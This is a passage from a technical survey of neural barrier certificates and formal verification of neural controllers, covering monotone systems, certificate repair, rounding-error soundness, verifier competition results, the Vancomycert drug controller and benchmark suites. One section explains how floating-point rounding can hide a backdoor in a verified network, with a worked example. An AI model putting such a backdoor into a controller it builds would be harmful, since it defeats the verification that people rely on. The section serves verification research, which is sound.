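The oscillators are similar. When all phases equal π/16, the upper limit of the initial set, the coupling forces vanish, and the lowest input reduces every phase. That input keeps the system safe for any number of oscillators. The ribosome model has random rates and no such uniform state, and it took the longest.

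The comparison with other tools mostly shows how much it helps to know that the system is monotone, since neither Fossil 2.0 nor Anand and Zamani's method uses this property. On the population model, Fossil 2.0 succeeded with two states but not with three or more within 12 hours. Anand and Zamani's method took 86 seconds and a million samples with two states and ran out of memory with 50.

Finitely many queries can refute monotonicity but not prove it, so it has to follow from physical knowledge. The running example has a monotone closed loop, but its unsafe set, |x| ≥ 2, is not closed upwards. In controller synthesis, the method also requires the input to increase with the state, which excludes ordinary negative feedback such as u = −2x. This restriction matters little for safety alone, because the lowest constant input is the safest choice in a monotone system.

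Alavi and colleagues argue that assuming monotonicity loses little generality, since any system embeds in a monotone one with more variables. The larger system tracks upper and lower bounds on the original state, but these bounds can drift apart. For a point circling the origin, any initial gap between the bounds grows exponentially, even though the point stays on its circle.

### One certificate per subsystem

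A system of many robots or vehicles may have no useful order on its states, but its structure can still reduce the work. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, give each agent i its own function Bᵢ, which depends only on that agent and its neighbours. Its rate of change must satisfy

Bᵢ' ≤ μᵢ₁B₁ + … + μᵢqB_q,

where q is the number of agents. The coefficients of the other agents are non-negative, and they are 0 for agents that are not neighbours. Suppose every function is at most 0 and Bᵢ reaches 0. Its own term vanishes and the others are at most 0, so Bᵢ cannot rise. These inequalities form a monotone system in the values of the certificates, even if the agents' motion is not monotone.

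Each verification query involves one agent's controller, so its size depends on the number of neighbours rather than the size of the team. Zhou and colleagues tested the method on four robots avoiding three obstacles and on a platoon of one lead vehicle and three followers. They fit neural networks to the dynamics and add a margin for the fitting error and the time step. But they measure the fitting error only at grid points, so a proof for the real system also needs a bound on the error between those points, such as an L·r term.

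They also propose reusing certificates from a small system in a larger one. As printed, their theorem does not allow this, because it matches each agent in the new system to a different agent in the old one, so the new system cannot have more agents. For the barrier functions alone, identical agents could share a certificate, since the inequality above is a separate condition for each agent.

### Repair after deployment

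A certificate can also become invalid when the surroundings change. Lv and colleagues place a box around a new obstacle, and inside it the first stage of their repair changes only the last layer of the certificate network. The certificate has the form B(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the output of the earlier layers and w holds the last layer's weights. In the running example, x² − 1 combines the features x² and 1 with weights 1 and −1. If the states from 0.7 to 0.8 become unsafe, changing the second weight to −0.3 gives x² − 0.3, which is valid again.

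With φ and the controller fixed, every barrier condition at a grid point is linear in the weights w, so a linear program can find them. The Lipschitz margins at these points depend on w, so the program limits the total size of the weights in advance. It minimises the total violation of the conditions. If the minimum is 0, the repair has succeeded inside the box. Otherwise, the violation becomes the loss for adjusting the controller.

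The first obstacle usually took the longest:

| System | Obstacle | Successful repair | Total time (s) | Retraining from scratch (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | first | last layer and controller | 68 | 1,516 |
| | second | last layer | 14 | failed |
| B2 | first | last layer and controller | 50 | 1,310 |
| | second | last layer and controller | 54 | failed |
| Mountain car | first | local retraining | 322 | 1,114 |
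| | second | last layer | 29 | failed |
| Pendulum | first | local retraining | 932 | failed |
| | second | last layer | 83 | failed |

"Failed" means that a repair produced no certificate within two hours. Later repairs were faster because they started from the previous local certificate. On the mountain car and the pendulum, repairs that started from the original certificate failed for every obstacle shown. On both systems, shrinking the box to 0.6 times its default size made the last-layer and controller repairs fail, and enlarging it to 1.4 times the default made local retraining necessary.

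Lv and colleagues also compared repair with shielding, which checks each action while the system runs and replaces unsafe ones. Over 200 runs of B1 with three new obstacles, repair took 96 seconds in total and every run was safe. Shielding took 573 seconds and succeeded in 97% of runs. Repair is worth the computing time when an obstacle stays in place and the system meets it repeatedly. The system has no guarantee near the obstacle until the repair is complete, which took over 15 minutes for the pendulum's first obstacle.

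The method assumes that sensors report the obstacle correctly and that the dynamics are known and unchanged. If the plant changes, for example through wear, the old certificate can fail anywhere, not just in one box. To handle this case, Nadali, Trivedi and Zamani (2024), in *Transfer of Safety Controllers Through Learning Deep Inverse Dynamics Model*, learn an inverse model, which finds the input that produces a desired motion, and use it to transfer a safety controller to another system. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) proposes checking the certificate while the system runs instead of verifying it exhaustively in advance, but this check covers only the behaviour it monitors.

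## Rounding errors, wrong verdicts and machine-checked proofs

The barrier conditions are statements about real numbers, but most programs that check them use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of every operation to about 16 significant digits in double precision or 7 in single precision. A method that is sound in exact arithmetic can therefore accept a false certificate when it runs.

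### Sums of squares that hold only approximately

A semidefinite solver stops once its equations hold to within a tolerance, typically around 10⁻⁷. The Gram matrix W it returns reproduces the polynomial q only up to small coefficient errors, called the residual, and W may have a slightly negative eigenvalue. This may be why Z3 refuted one of the five SOSTOOLS certificates that Peruffo and colleagues gave it.

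In the running example, a solver's tolerance can make it accept a false certificate. If the input error can be as large as ε, the sum-of-squares proof for B = x² − 1 leaves a constant term 1 − ε² − η, which must not be negative. For ε = 1.00000001 and η = 0, this constant is about −2 × 10⁻⁸, which a solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁷ treats as 0. The certificate is false because at x = 1 the largest error pushes the state outwards. With η = 10⁻⁶, the constant is about −1.02 × 10⁻⁶, so the solver rejects the certificate.

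A margin in the eigenvalues of W can also make up for the residual. Suppose W has s rows and no coefficient of the residual exceeds δ in absolute value. We can spread the residual over a matrix R, with entries no larger than δ in absolute value, so that W + R reproduces q exactly. The eigenvalues of R lie between −sδ and sδ. If every eigenvalue of W is at least sδ, then W + R has no negative eigenvalue, which proves that q is a sum of squares without computing the squares. For 66 rows and δ = 10⁻⁸, the margin is only 6.6 × 10⁻⁷. Roux, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan build this margin into the problem before solving it, a step they call padding.

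Padding fails if the exact matrix must have an eigenvalue of 0, as it must for x² − 2xe + e² from the proof above. One fix is to change the multiplier λ from −1 to −0.9. This gives 1.1x² − 2xe + e², whose smallest eigenvalue is about 0.05, but the proof then covers errors only up to about 0.95 instead of 1. Another fix is to round the entries of W to nearby fractions and check everything in exact arithmetic. An entry of −0.99999998 becomes −1, which gives back the square (x − e)². For a matrix with a zero eigenvalue, this works only if the true entries are simple fractions.

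### A bound of exactly zero

In the discrete-time example, splitting the states at 0.5 gave an upper bound of exactly 0 on B after a step from the upper half:

1.1 · 1 − 0.2 · 0.5 − 1 = 0.

Double precision cannot store 1.1 or 0.2 exactly. Evaluating the sum from left to right gives 0, so the verifier accepts. Computing 1.1 − 1 first gives about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the verifier rejects. The exact bound for the stored weights is also positive, so accepting is a mistake, but it is harmless here because the true maximum is −0.1.

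Outward rounding avoids this mistake by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed interval always contains the exact one. The bound above becomes about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the verifier has to split again. On the interval from 0.75 to 1, the bound is −0.05, which is too far from 0 for rounding to matter.

### Local optima and rounded weights

A verifier that searches for the worst violation must find the global maximum, but many nonlinear optimisers find only a nearby local maximum. For the controller with the narrow spike between x = 0.30 and x = 0.31, an optimiser that starts at x = 0.5 and maximises B after the step moves to x = 1 and returns −0.1. The true maximum is about 1.27, at x = 0.305.

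The 2023 method of Zhang and colleagues has this weakness, as Ren and colleagues warned, which may be why it passed a certificate that cannot be valid. Optimisers are more reliable for refuting certificates than for proving them, because any violation they find is real, even if it is not the worst one.

SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition for neural network verifiers, uses optimisers for both purposes. It reports that a property holds if its sampling and optimisation find no violation, and its developer describes these verdicts as unsound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) records two wrong answers from SobolBox on 21 problems about image generators, and this method is probably the cause.

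Turning a network into a formula can introduce another error if the translator rounds the weights. Rounding is harmless for FOSSIL's certificates, since the solver checks the rounded version. But if the translator rounds a controller's weights, the proof does not cover the network that runs. With 1,000 tanh neurons, as in the largest steering controller, rounding the output weights to three decimals can change the output by up to 0.5. The engineer must either deploy the rounded network or include the difference in the proof as an input error.

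### The deployed network

Even a verifier with perfect arithmetic proves a property of the network as a function of real numbers, but the deployed network computes in floating point, where the order of additions can change the result. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ evaluated from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) use rounding errors to build networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but badly in a particular deployment environment. None of the verifiers they tested correctly bounded the outputs of the deployed networks.

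A similar backdoor works in the running example. Suppose an attacker adds 20(1 − s) to the controller's output, where s is the sum 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In exact arithmetic, s is 1 and the added term is 0, so the proof still holds. On a computer that adds from left to right, s is 0, and the extra input of 20 moves the state from 0.5 to 2.45 in one step.

Outward rounding reveals this backdoor only if the verifier adds in the same order as the deployed program. If the verifier adds from left to right, it finds that s lies between 0 and 2, a range that includes the actual value. If it cancels the large numbers first, it gets exactly 1 and misses the backdoor. Parallel hardware can change the order from one run to the next, and Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound in that case.

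They also describe two earlier attacks. Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding inside the verifier's mixed-integer solver, a weakness that sound bound propagation does not have. Jia and Rinard's attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different numerical precision.

Rounding is less of a problem in networks without such large weights. If intermediate results stay below 100, a double-precision addition or multiplication is off by at most about 10⁻¹⁴. A million of these errors add up to at most about 10⁻⁸ unless later layers amplify them, so a margin of 0.1 is ample. In single precision, the errors from a million operations could add up to about 4, so the engineer has to calculate a bound for the actual network. Fixed-point arithmetic makes this easier because each rounding error has a known limit.

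### Wrong verdicts on record

Another way to cover the deployed network is to verify its program code, including the floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that 3% of all verdicts from general software verifiers were wrong on 912 such problems with known answers. More than a third of Pinaka's definite verdicts and a quarter of UAutomizer's were wrong, but all these errors were false alarms. PeSCo made the more dangerous error, with around 17% wrong "safe" verdicts, while ESBMC made no errors.

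The 2026 competition for neural network verifiers had 3,373 problems in its main track. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect:

| Tool | Incorrect answers | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | most benchmarks, 661 of them on sentence classifiers |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 2 on malware classifiers, 1 on neural safety certificates, 1 on aircraft collision avoidance |
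| SuperSimple | 14 | networks that encode logic puzzles |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distorted images, 3 on aircraft collision avoidance |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generators |
| CORA | 1 | networks that encode logic puzzles |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These published counts combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer attributes many of its errors to a bug that corrupted counterexamples after the tool had found them. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no incorrect answers, although an AI coding tool wrote its code.

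SoundnessBench is a benchmark for exposing false proofs. Some of its problems contain deliberately planted counterexamples that the usual gradient search is unlikely to find, so a verifier with a bug may report that the property holds. On most other benchmarks, the right answers aren't known in advance, so a claim that a property holds counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

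ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems about image-classifying transformers, while alpha-beta-CROWN, the overall winner, reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most problems with counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but an unsound tool could have achieved the same score. Of the eight problems with counterexamples on the distorted images, ACT answered one correctly, and it received seven penalties.

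Rounding also complicates the judging. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints slightly, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output misses its constraints by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof.

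### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can test a counterexample by running the network on it, but verifiers usually give no evidence when they report that a property holds. Ladner and colleagues list making proofs mandatory as a long-term goal for the competition.

For ReLU networks, such a proof can consist of the weights from Farkas's lemma. In the running example, a violation at a positive state would require x ≤ 1 and 0.9x > 1. Multiplying the first inequality by 0.9 gives 0.9x ≤ 0.9, which combines with the second to give 1 < 0.9, a contradiction. The proof is the pair of weights 0.9 and 1. A small program can check it with exact fractions, regardless of how the verifier found the weights.

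With branch and bound, the proof needs one set of weights for every final branch, and the checker must also confirm that the branches cover all cases. An error in the verifier then causes a rejected proof instead of a false certificate. However, a hard problem may have millions of branches to store and check.

A proof assistant goes further by checking general mathematics, including induction and calculus, step by step. SMTCoq connects the two approaches by using a verified checker to replay an SMT solver's proof inside the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq).

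### VerSAILLE: deriving the network's specification from a control proof

VerSAILLE, which Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer published in 2024, splits the proof between a theorem prover and a network verifier. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as starting from a control envelope, a rule that defines which control inputs are allowed in each state. The theorem prover, KeYmaera X, proves that any controller that obeys the rule keeps the system safe indefinitely. VerSAILLE then turns the rule into a specification, and the verifier checks the network against it. Teuber and colleagues demonstrated the method on aircraft collision avoidance.

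In the discrete-time example, the next state is 1.1x + 0.1u, which stays between −1 and 1 exactly when

−10 − 11x ≤ u ≤ 10 − 11x.

A theorem prover can prove this once, for all controllers. The network verifier then only has to show that the network's output lies between these limits for every x from −1 to 1. The output −2x stays within them, but the controller with the spike fails because its output at x = 0.305 is about 19.4, above the upper limit of about 6.6.

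With this division, the network verifier never has to handle the plant. KeYmaera X can also reason about differential equations that have no solution formula. The proof still relies on the network verifier's verdict, the model of the plant and the program that runs the network. A rounding error in the verifier could therefore cause it to accept an unsafe network.

### Vancomycert: a drug controller verified in two systems

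Vancomycert is a neural controller for the antibiotic vancomycin, which can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood becomes too high. Every 12 hours, the network chooses a dose from the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 ReLU neurons. In the model, a dose D raises the concentration t hours later by

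C(D, t) = D·kₐ/(V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and V is the volume through which the drug spreads. For example, with rates of 1 and 0.1 per hour, the rise peaks after 2.6 hours at 0.77D/V.

The network has to satisfy one condition: for every concentration c up to the safe limit, c plus the peak from the new dose must not exceed the limit. The peak is proportional to the dose, so the condition is linear in the network's output, and Marabou can check it.

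Rocq then proves safety by induction on the number of doses. When each new dose is given, all earlier doses have passed their peaks, so the drug left from them only decreases. The total therefore never exceeds c plus the new peak. With B defined as the concentration minus the limit, this is a discrete-time barrier argument that also covers the hours between doses.

The peak formula contains exponentials, which are generally irrational, so the specification replaces them with fractions slightly above or below the true values, and the proof assistant has to confirm these bounds. The rounding direction depends on which of the two rates is larger. The paper's text swaps the two cases, but its specification has them right.

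#### What Rocq does not check

The specification language Vehicle translates one specification into queries for Marabou and a statement for Rocq. It doesn't give Rocq a proof of that statement, so the network's property enters Rocq as an axiom. A bug in Vehicle or Marabou could therefore invalidate the result without Rocq detecting it.

Another difficulty was that Marabou cannot handle strict inequalities such as "greater than". To prove that an output is at most some limit, Vehicle needs to check whether the output can exceed the limit, but it instead checks whether the output can equal or exceed it. Sirman and colleagues call this unsound. For an upper limit on an output, though, the change only makes the test harder to pass, so it can produce a false counterexample but not a false proof.

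Strict inequalities in the specification avoid the problem, but they require the network's output to be positive, and a patient exactly at the limit can safely receive only a dose of 0. Above 99% of the limit, the specification therefore requires the output to be below a small threshold and treats it as 0. The proof applies only if the dosing device also treats that output as 0.

The theorem, as printed, also omits the drug already in the blood at the start. The initial concentration determines the first dose, but the total includes only the doses the controller gives. The same argument would cover the initial drug, since it too only decreases after being absorbed. Rocq cannot detect this kind of omission, because the theorem is true but weaker than intended.

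### What a proof still trusts

Even a machine-checked proof relies on several assumptions, and most of them have already failed in some published case.

| Assumption | Example of a failure or gap | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions imply safety | The relaxed condition of 2004 | A proof assistant |
| The theorem states what its authors intended | The initial drug missing from Vancomycert's total | A careful reader |
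| The formula describes the network | Rounded weights | A verified translator |
| The verifier's verdict is correct | False "safe" verdicts from PeSCo | An independent proof checker |
| The deployed program computes the verified function | Backdoors triggered by rounding | Verification of the program code |
| The plant follows the model | Oral doses in Vancomycert's model | Measurements, but only in part |

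No checker can remove the last assumption, that the model matches the patient. Vancomycert's model assumes that the patient swallows the drug and absorbs it gradually, but hospitals give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. A short infusion raises the concentration by almost D/V, up to 29% more than the peak of 0.77D/V in the example above. The proof also uses a fixed volume V, although the simulations that produced the training data adjusted it for age and weight. If a patient's true volume is 10% smaller, every dose raises the concentration by 11% more than the proof allows for.

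A margin can cover such differences if their size has a known limit. In the running example, it covers errors in x' below 1. Measurements can disprove such a limit but not prove it, because the plant may behave differently under unmeasured conditions.

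## Software tools and benchmark suites compared

Some public tools search for a barrier certificate and prove it valid, while others only check one that the user supplies. PRoTECT, by Wooding, Horbanov and Lavaei, is the only tool in the table below that uses no neural network. It searches for polynomial certificates with sum-of-squares programs and tries several polynomial degrees in parallel.

| Tool | Systems | Certificate | Verifier | Guarantee | State in 2026 |
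|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOSSIL | Deterministic, continuous or discrete time; can train a controller | Neural network | SMT solver | Safe for all time inside the region | Public, with a new paper in 2026; does not install on Apple's own chips |
| SynNBC | Polynomial, continuous time; the 2024 version adds neural controllers | Network that computes a polynomial | Sums of squares | As for FOSSIL, up to the solver's tolerance | Ran in the May 2026 comparison |
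| PRoTECT | Polynomial, continuous or discrete time, with or without noise | Polynomial | Sums of squares | As for SynNBC, or a bound on the probability of failure | Ran in the May 2026 comparison |
| CORA, set-based training | Continuous time, nonlinear | Neural network | Set bounds inside the training loss | Safe for all time inside the region | CORA is active; its developers promised this code for the next release |
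| alpha-beta-CROWN | Any closed loop that the user can write as a computation graph | Supplied by the user | Bound propagation, branch and bound | Whatever conditions the user encodes | Active; won the 2026 competition |
| cersyve | Discrete time, with a given control policy | ReLU network | Neural network verifier | Invariance within a bounded state space | Public Julia code |

CORA's method needs only an enclosure of the closed-loop system's motion, so in principle it could also handle a neural controller, but its published tests do not include one.

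### Four tools on 13 problems

In May 2026, Kranzlmüller and colleagues compared their set-based training with FOSSIL, SynNBC and PRoTECT on 13 problems, using ten random seeds. The table shows mean times in seconds. A percentage marks a success rate below 100%, and a dash means every run failed or the tool could not accept the problem.

| Problem | States | Set-based training | FOSSIL | SynNBC | PRoTECT |
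|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Sets | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | – | 0.2 |
| Two Barriers | 2 | 0.6 | 2.8 | – | – |
| Peruffo | 4 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 11.6 | 0.8 |
| Peruffo | 6 | 3.1 | 12.2 (70%) | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Peruffo | 8 | 1.0 | 47.7 (80%) | 25.6 | 67.8 |
| Darboux | 2 | 5.2 | 5.7 (90%) | – | – |
| Polynomial | 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Lyapunov | 3 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 16.9 |
| Exponential | 2 | 19.0 | 0.1 | – | – |
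| Ratschan | 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | – | – |
| Ratschan | 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | – | – |
| Ratschan | 7 | 0.6 | 1.0 | – | – |
| Ratschan | 9 | 1.1 | 1.6 | – | – |

Set-based training succeeded in every run, but its developers ran the comparison and tuned their method for each problem. They describe FOSSIL as consistently slower, although it was faster on four problems in their results. They also write that PRoTECT cannot handle problems with several unsafe sets, yet it solved Three Sets in all ten runs.

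FOSSIL ran on a faster processor because it could not be installed on the Apple laptop used for the other tools. Its slow results are therefore stronger evidence than its fast ones. The differences in success rate come from few runs. On the six-state Peruffo system, FOSSIL failed three times and set-based training never failed, in 20 runs between them. If the two were equally reliable, all three failures would be FOSSIL's about one time in ten.

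The largest differences in speed come from how the two methods work. On the Exponential problem, FOSSIL's first candidate usually passed the solver's check, so it finished in 0.1 seconds. Set-based training took about 1,800 training steps and had to enclose the zero level set again at each one. On the eight-state Peruffo system, FOSSIL needed an average of 17 rounds of training and checking, each with up to 1,000 training steps.

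On the Peruffo systems, PRoTECT took about nine times as long for every two extra state variables, which fits the rapid growth of sum-of-squares programs. Neither PRoTECT nor SynNBC accepts the sines and exponentials in the last five problems.

### What the standard problems measure

Darboux, the Peruffo family and the Ratschan family recur in many papers on neural certificates. Darboux is the system

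x₁' = x₂ + 2x₁x₂, x₂' = −x₁ + 2x₁² − x₂²

on the square where both variables lie between −2 and 2. It starts with x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2, and it is unsafe wherever x₁ + x₂² ≤ 0.

The problem has a reputation for being hard, but a quadratic function proves it safe:

B = 8x₁² − 10x₁ + 5 − 12x₂².

B is at most −7 on the initial states and at least 4.875 on the unsafe ones. Its Lie derivative is −2x₂B, so B cannot change sign along a trajectory. A polynomial that divides its own Lie derivative is called a Darboux polynomial, which explains the problem's name.

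However, the Lie derivative of this B is 0 all along the boundary, so it fails the strict barrier condition. Changing the constant 5 doesn't help, because B would then rise on part of the boundary. This may be why searches that require a strict decrease had trouble with the problem.

SynNBC and PRoTECT failed on Darboux because they had to enclose the unsafe set in a box. The smallest such box spans −2 to 0 in x₁ and −1.41 to 1.41 in x₂. It touches the initial set where x₁ = 0 and x₂ lies between 1 and 1.41, so no certificate can separate the two sets. Kranzlmüller and colleagues instead enclosed the unsafe set in a zonotope whose sides are tangent to the parabola.

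#### High dimensions with simple answers

The Peruffo systems are linear chains in which each variable is the derivative of the one before it. (The formula printed with the comparison has one entry too many.) In the eight-state version, the last variable obeys

x₈' = −576x₁ − 2400x₂ − 4180x₃ − 3980x₄ − 2273x₅ − 800x₆ − 170x₇ − 20x₈.

All eight variables start between 0.9 and 1.1, and the system is unsafe if all of them lie between −2.2 and −1.8. Let y be the weighted average of the variables with weights 576, 1824, 2356, 1624, 649, 151, 19 and 1, which add up to 7,200. Substituting the system's equations gives y' = −y, which is the running example. The function B = −y − 1 is at most −1.9 on the initial states and at least 0.8 on the unsafe ones, and B falls at a rate of 1 where B = 0.

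A linear certificate with a wide margin exists for this problem. Its weights are a left eigenvector of the system's matrix, which standard software computes in well under a second. FOSSIL's failures on the problem are therefore due to a weakness in its search. But success on it is only weak evidence of how well a tool would handle eight variables that interact nonlinearly.

The Ratschan systems combine a variable x₁ that rises at a rate of about 1 with one to four pendulum-like oscillators. All variables stay between −0.3 and 0.3 in the region under study. The system starts with x₁ between −0.3 and 0 and the others between −0.2 and 0.3. It is unsafe when x₁ lies between −0.2 and −0.15 and all the others lie between −0.3 and −0.25. For the three-, five-, seven- and nine-state versions alike,

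B = −x₁ − 3.2x₂ − 0.945

is a certificate. It is at most −0.005 on the initial states and at least 0.005 on the unsafe ones. Since x₁ rises at a rate of at least 0.976 and x₂' = x₃ is at least −0.3, B always falls at a rate of at least 0.016. The extra oscillators barely affect the proof.

The proof also covers very little time, because x₁ keeps rising and every trajectory leaves the region within 0.62 time units. The certificate does not cover what happens afterwards.

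Eight of the 13 certificates that set-based training found are linear functions, and none of the 13 systems contains a neural controller. The comparison therefore tests how reliably the tools find certificates for small closed loops, but not how they would handle systems with neural controllers.

### cersyve: certificates with a controller included

The cersyve benchmark includes controllers and covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables, some with nonlinear dynamics. Each task comes with two certificates, one after initial training and one after fine-tuning. The neural network verification competitions of 2025 and 2026 both used 12 of these certificates.

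Each problem is a single ReLU network with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters that combines the certificate, the dynamics, the control policy and the safety constraint. For the running example, the network would take the state x, compute the control input and the next state 0.9x, and return values that depend on B(x) and B(0.9x). The verifier must show that every state in the certified set obeys the constraint and that no step leaves the set.

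Most problems in the competition involve only inputs close to one data point, such as slightly altered versions of an image, whereas cersyve uses the whole bounded state space as input. The combined network contains only linear layers and ReLUs, so any nonlinear dynamics must be represented by a piecewise-linear model, and the proof does not cover that model's error.

The table shows how many certificates each verifier proved and refuted, according to Kaulen and colleagues for 2025 and Ladner and colleagues for 2026. A penalty means a wrong answer or a missing or invalid counterexample.

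| Verifier | 2025: proved / refuted | 2026: proved / refuted |
|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 6 / 6 | 6 / 6 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 / 6 | 6 / 6 |
| Vibecheck | – | 6 / 6 |
| PyRAT | 2 / 6 | 5 / 6 |
| CORA | 6 / 5, 1 penalty | 5 / 6 |
| ACT | – | 3 / 6 |
| NNV | 0 / 3 | 1 / 4 |
| SobolBox | 0 / 6 | 0 / 6 |
| SuperSimple | – | 0 / 6 |
| n2v | – | 0 / 6 |
| nnenum | – | 0 / 3, 1 penalty |
| Agate | – | 0 / 0, 6 penalties |

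In 2025, only alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 12 problems. In 2026, three of the 12 verifiers did, with a time budget of about 0.3 hours for the whole set, or 90 seconds per problem, so the set no longer separates the best tools.

Even SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, refuted all six false certificates, but it proved none of the valid ones. It searches for counterexamples by gradient descent and then tries bound propagation without splitting the problem. Proving the valid certificates is harder because a verifier has to divide the problem into many parts.

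Better algorithms may not explain all of the progress. PyRAT moved from a CPU-only machine to one with a graphics processor, and its developers promise protection from rounding errors only for runs on the CPU. NeuralSAT went from four proofs to six, but the two competition reports list the same code version for it. Either the listing is out of date or the improvement came from something other than the code.

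The competition's new file format could matter more for certificates than these scores. The old format could not express a property that applies the same network twice, as the invariance condition does with B(x) and B(F(x)). This is one reason to merge everything into one network. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, allows several networks, repeated use of one network and nonlinear operations. A certificate problem could therefore keep the plant's own equations instead of a ReLU model, if the verifiers support them. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track had a version in the new format, and they aim to switch to it fully in 2027.

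### Closed loops and language models

ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of tools for continuous and hybrid systems, has a category for plants with neural controllers. Its problems include a quadrotor with 12 state variables, more than any system in the May 2026 comparison. Tools such as CORA and NNV enclose the states that the system can reach, one control step at a time, up to a fixed time. A successful run proves safety only until that time and does not produce an invariant. The category therefore tests tools on neural controllers, which the standard certificate problems leave out, but does not require a safety guarantee without a time limit, which is what makes a certificate valuable.

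*BarrierBench* (2025) tests whether language models can write certificates for 100 linear and nonlinear systems, in discrete and continuous time. For some systems, the model also has to design a controller. The model proposes a form for the certificate and revises it after failed attempts, and an SMT solver checks every candidate. This method found valid certificates for more than 90% of the systems. That result comes from 2025 models and probably understates what current ones can do.

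Many textbook systems have short certificates, like those above for Darboux and the Peruffo chain, that a model can find by recognising the structure of the equations. A neural controller with thousands of weights has no such recognisable structure, so a high score on BarrierBench does not show that a model can find certificates for systems with such controllers.
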